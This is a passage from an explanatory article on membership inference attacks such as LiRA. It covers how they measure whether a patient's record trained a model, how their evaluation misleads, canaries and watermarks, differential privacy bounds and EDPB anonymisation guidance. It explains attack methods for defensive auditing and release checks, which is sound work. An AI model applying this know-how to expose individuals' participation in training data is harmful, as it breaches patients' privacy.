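ratio = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²)

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attack reports that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the model under test gives an unusual patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95, which is a score of 2.94. The comparison models average 3 when trained with her record and 1 when trained without it, and both standard deviations are 1. This gives a ratio of about 6.6, meaning the score is that many times as likely if the model trained on her record. For a textbook case, the averages might be 3.1 and 3. The same probability then gives a ratio of about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

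### Why the average can hide the people at risk

Suppose 1,000 patients were in the training data and another 1,000 were not. One attack identifies 50 of the members with no false alarms and guesses at random about everyone else, so it is right about 51% of the time. A second attack is right 60% of the time but can't identify any particular patient with confidence. Average accuracy would rank the second attack higher, even though only the first exposes anyone. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

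That rate is still an average over people. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aerni and others in which the attack caught 4% of members on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but succeeded up to 99.9% of the time on the most exposed records. Staff who relied on the 4% would not know that the attack could detect some people's participation almost every time. Measuring the risk for each person separately takes a lot of computation, because seeing even one false positive at a rate of 0.1% requires about 1,000 models trained without that person's record. Most evaluations therefore pool the results for many records.

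Jälkö and colleagues also show that the usual procedure exaggerates the risk. The comparison models are all trained on data from the same limited pool, often half of it each, so they differ less from one another than models trained on fresh data would. When each model uses half the pool, the measured variance can be as low as half the true variance. This makes the two distributions look further apart than they are, and a true AUROC of 0.76 could appear as 0.84.

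The reliability of a positive result depends on what share of the candidate records was in the training data. For an attack with a true positive rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, 95% of positive results are correct if half the candidates were in the training data, but only 17% are correct if one in 100 was.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that when members made up 10% or less of the candidates and the attacker had to set the threshold using only the comparison models, the share of correct results often fell well below earlier, near-perfect figures. LiRA was also much weaker against models trained with standard measures against overfitting. These results are reassuring about an outsider who knows little, but less so about an employer who knows that an employee attended the clinic that ran the study,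 because that employee is much more likely than a random person to have been a member.

An attack can also flag different records when the same model is trained again. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a comparison of six leading attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of the records flagged in at least one of two runs, fewer than 40% were flagged in both. A single run is therefore a poor way to find the few patients who need extra protection.

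### Screening a model by its weights

LiRA is expensive because it can require hundreds of comparison models. Preen and Smith tested whether statistics of the weights alone could predict its results. Their main statistic is the stable rank of a layer's table of weights, W:

stable rank = ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squared weights, and the denominator is the square of the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. If a layer stretches inputs by factors of 4, 2 and 2 along three perpendicular directions, its stable rank is (16 + 4 + 4)/16 = 1.5. If it stretches them by 4 along all three, its stable rank is 3. Stable rank is therefore roughly the number of directions that matter to the layer. According to the theory behind these statistics, a high value means that the layer still resembles a random one and has spare capacity, which it could use to memorise records.

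Preen and Smith trained 44 fully connected networks on each of two public datasets, the CIFAR-10 photograph collection and Volkert, a table with 58,310 rows and 180 numerical features. The networks varied in depth, width and training settings. They attacked each network with LiRA, using 64 comparison models, and calculated rank correlations between the attack's success and several measures that take little computation. One of these measures, the log α-norm, combines the size of a layer's stretching factors with how quickly they tail off.

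| Measure | Attack's AUROC, photographs | Attack's AUROC, table | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, photographs | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted the attack's average success better than the accuracy gap, the usual easily computed warning sign. But it didn't predict the rate of confident identifications. On the photographs there was no relationship, and on the tabular data the networks with higher stable rank were less exposed. Preen and Smith think stable rank mostly reflected network size here, since larger layers naturally have higher values. If so, it may be of little use for comparing versions of the same design. The study has only four networks of each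 shape per dataset, too few to check this.

They also tried to sort the networks into high and low risk, counting a network as high-risk if LiRA identified more than 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The log α-norm separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79 on the photographs and 0.70 on the table. Stable rank scored 0.67 on the photographs and 0.29 on the table, which is worse than guessing. The accuracy gap scored 0.47 and 0.79. Combining the gap with the log α-norm gave 0.77 on both datasets, but the researchers fitted and tested this combination on the same networks.

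With scores of 0.70 to 0.79, the log α-norm would rank a low-risk network as more dangerous than a high-risk one in 21% to 30% of pairs. The measure could help staff decide which models to attack first, but it is far too unreliable to clear a model for release. Preen and Smith acknowledge that the results may not extend to other designs, because they tested only simple networks and a single attack.

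The ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss is also a strong alternative to the weight statistics. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely follows this ratio, which can be large even if the accuracy gap is small. A research environment has both sets of data and can calculate the ratio with little computation, so the weight statistics would have to outperform it to be worth using. Preen and Smith compared the weight statistics only with measures based on accuracy.

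### Why an outsider can't use the attack as proof

Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a model on its records without permission. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the hospital can't prove this with an attack like LiRA. To convince a judge, it would have to show that the attack rarely accuses the innocent:

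false positive rate = P(attack reports "member" | model trained without the record)

This probability is over all the models the company might have trained without the record. The hospital can't produce such models, because it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method. Even if it did, retraining a large model would cost too much.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to run the attack on documents written after the model's training ended, which can't have been in the training data. But newer documents mention newer events, so the model may treat them differently for that reason alone. Documents from just before and just after the end of training are more alike, but the test then works only for that short period. The company may also have collected its data much earlier, in which case none of these documents were in the training data.

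Another substitute is to compare a published text with versions that the author could equally well have published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because reviews and fan sites use that name.

Testing the attack on other records, even perfectly matched ones, wouldn't give the right false positive rate for this record. Suppose the attack treats a low error on a record as a sign that the model was trained on it. If half of all models trained without this record have a low error on it, but no model has a low error on any other unseen record, the test would give a false positive rate of zero, while the rate for this record is 50%.

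Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how a company could exploit such weaknesses in court. They collected or generated images that the model had not trained on but that closely resembled ones an attack had flagged. The attack's false positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times its rate on the whole dataset. An attack might similarly flag a patient because the model trained on someone else with the same rare disease. Investigators can still treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence.

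The argument still allows membership inference as a release check. Zhang and colleagues accept the method when the auditor controls the training data and can retrain the model without a given record. A research environment can usually do both.

### Planting a canary

Before sharing its data, a hospital can create the comparison it would otherwise lack. It writes 1,000 meaningless reference numbers in the same format, inserts one chosen at random, called a canary, into the data, and keeps the other 999 secret. Once the company's model is available, the hospital measures the model's loss on all 1,000 numbers and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

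If the model never trained on the canary, nothing distinguishes it from the other 999, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000. More generally, with N candidates, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most

k/N

The hospital doesn't need to retrain the model, because the test relies on the randomness of the hospital's own draw, not of the training. The hospital must draw the number truly at random, and nobody else may copy it into other documents. The hospital must also report every test it runs, because if it planted 1,000 canaries, it should expect one of them to rank first by luck.

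A watermark applies the same idea to a whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner slightly favours green words when writing. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words where chance would produce about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Watermarking medical records would be harder, because changing a word may change the meaning. Extracting a long, unpredictable passage from a model can also serve as proof that the model was trained on it, as with the recited books.

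Staff can use canaries inside a research environment as well, to measure how much a model memorises. The standard measure is

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

A canary that ranks first among 1,000 has an exposure of about 10, and one that ranks 500th has an exposure of 1.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) warn in *Secrets Everywhere* that canaries can understate the danger to real records. They studied models that predict where a person will go next. A random number doesn't help with this task, so a model is less likely to learn it than a person's daily route, which is useful for prediction but also private. The researchers compared each real route with realistic alternatives based on people with similar habits. In some settings, up to 85% of the routes in the training data showed strong signs of memorisation, which didn't correlate with canary exposure. The order of a patient's diagnoses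 may pose the same problem, so staff should test real records too.

### What differential privacy guarantees

An attack measures only what that attack can achieve. Differential privacy limits what any attack could achieve. It is a property of a training procedure M that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible models:

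P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

To see what this means for an attacker, let S be all the models for which a given attack would report "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right its false positive rate:

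true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula sets no limit at that false positive rate.

Auditors can use the same formula in reverse. Suppose an attack catches 2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Taking δ as zero,

ε ≥ ln(0.02 / 0.001) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

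If the developer had promised an ε of 1, this would point to an error in the software or in the proof. But 3 is only a minimum. A better attack might catch 10% of members, which would raise the minimum to 4.6. In the experiment by Aerni and others, the average rate of 4% implies an ε of at least 3.7, and the 99.9% rate for the most exposed records implies at least 6.9. An attack that finds nothing gives a minimum of zero and no maximum.

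These calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but low rates come from very few cases. If the 0.1% came from four false alarms among 4,000 non-members, the true rate could plausibly be 0.25%, and the minimum would fall from 3.0 to 2.1.

A maximum for ε has to come from the training procedure. In the usual method, the program computes each record's gradient separately at every step, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to their sum. The limit caps how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides that change. Researchers can calculate ε and δ from the limit, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data used at each step.

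A patient's privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee is ε for a single scan, with δ = 0, then a patient with five scans in the data has a weaker guarantee of 5ε.

Jebreel and Sánchez consider the guarantee of differential privacy meaningful only when ε is about 1 or less, and note that the extra computing and loss of accuracy discourage many developers from using it. Strobel and Shokri cite a study by Bagdasaryan and others, which found that smaller groups tend to lose more accuracy than larger ones. They suggest that a model depends more on memorising individual cases when it has few examples from a group, and that differential privacy suppresses this memorisation.

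Correcting unfairness can in turn weaken privacy. Strobel and Shokri describe an experiment on law school admissions in which forcing a model to treat groups more equally raised the privacy risk for the disadvantaged group. Staff should therefore measure the subgroup gaps again after adding noise, and repeat the membership attack after narrowing the gaps.

### When European regulators accept a model as anonymous

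The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous data, so a hospital can share a model much more freely if it counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, set out the standard in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, must both be "insignificant", given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case whether a model meets this standard.

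The standard protects every individual, so a low average attack success rate isn't enough to meet it. The opinion tells authorities to check whether developers used effective protections such as differential privacy. It also says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Developers should document who tested the model, how, and what they found. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use, so releasing a model from a secure environment can raise the standard of proof. The opinion sets no maximum for ε or for an attack's success rate.

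In July 2026, the EDPB published more detailed draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Data count as anonymous if nobody can isolate a single person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. Data that fail any of these tests need further analysis. The inference test matters most for models because they don't normally contain separate records.

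An inference fails this test only if it depends on the person's own data. The draft suggests checking this by comparing what someone can infer with and without that person's record, which is also the comparison behind LiRA and differential privacy. For example, if a bank uses old loan data to predict that a new applicant will default, the prediction doesn't show that the data are personal, because they never included the applicant's record.

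The EDPB considers a technique successful even if it identifies only one person, but the attacker must be able to tell who that person is. In one of its examples, someone guesses the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right, without knowing which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a success. The example supports measuring attacks at a low false positive rate, where a positive result gives the attacker some confidence, but it doesn't settle how much confidence is enough. In the earlier calculation with one member per 100 candidates, a positive result raised the probability of membership from 1% to 17%. An insurer might act on such a result, even though most of them would be wrong.

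The same dataset can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A model might therefore be anonymous for a company that has no patient records to test against it, but not for the hospital that supplied the training records. Sidley adds that the final guidelines will replace guidance from 2014. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 30 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026).

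The draft recommends a safety margin because recipients may later gain access to leaked data or better techniques. The margin is especially important for models with public weights, since the research environment can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
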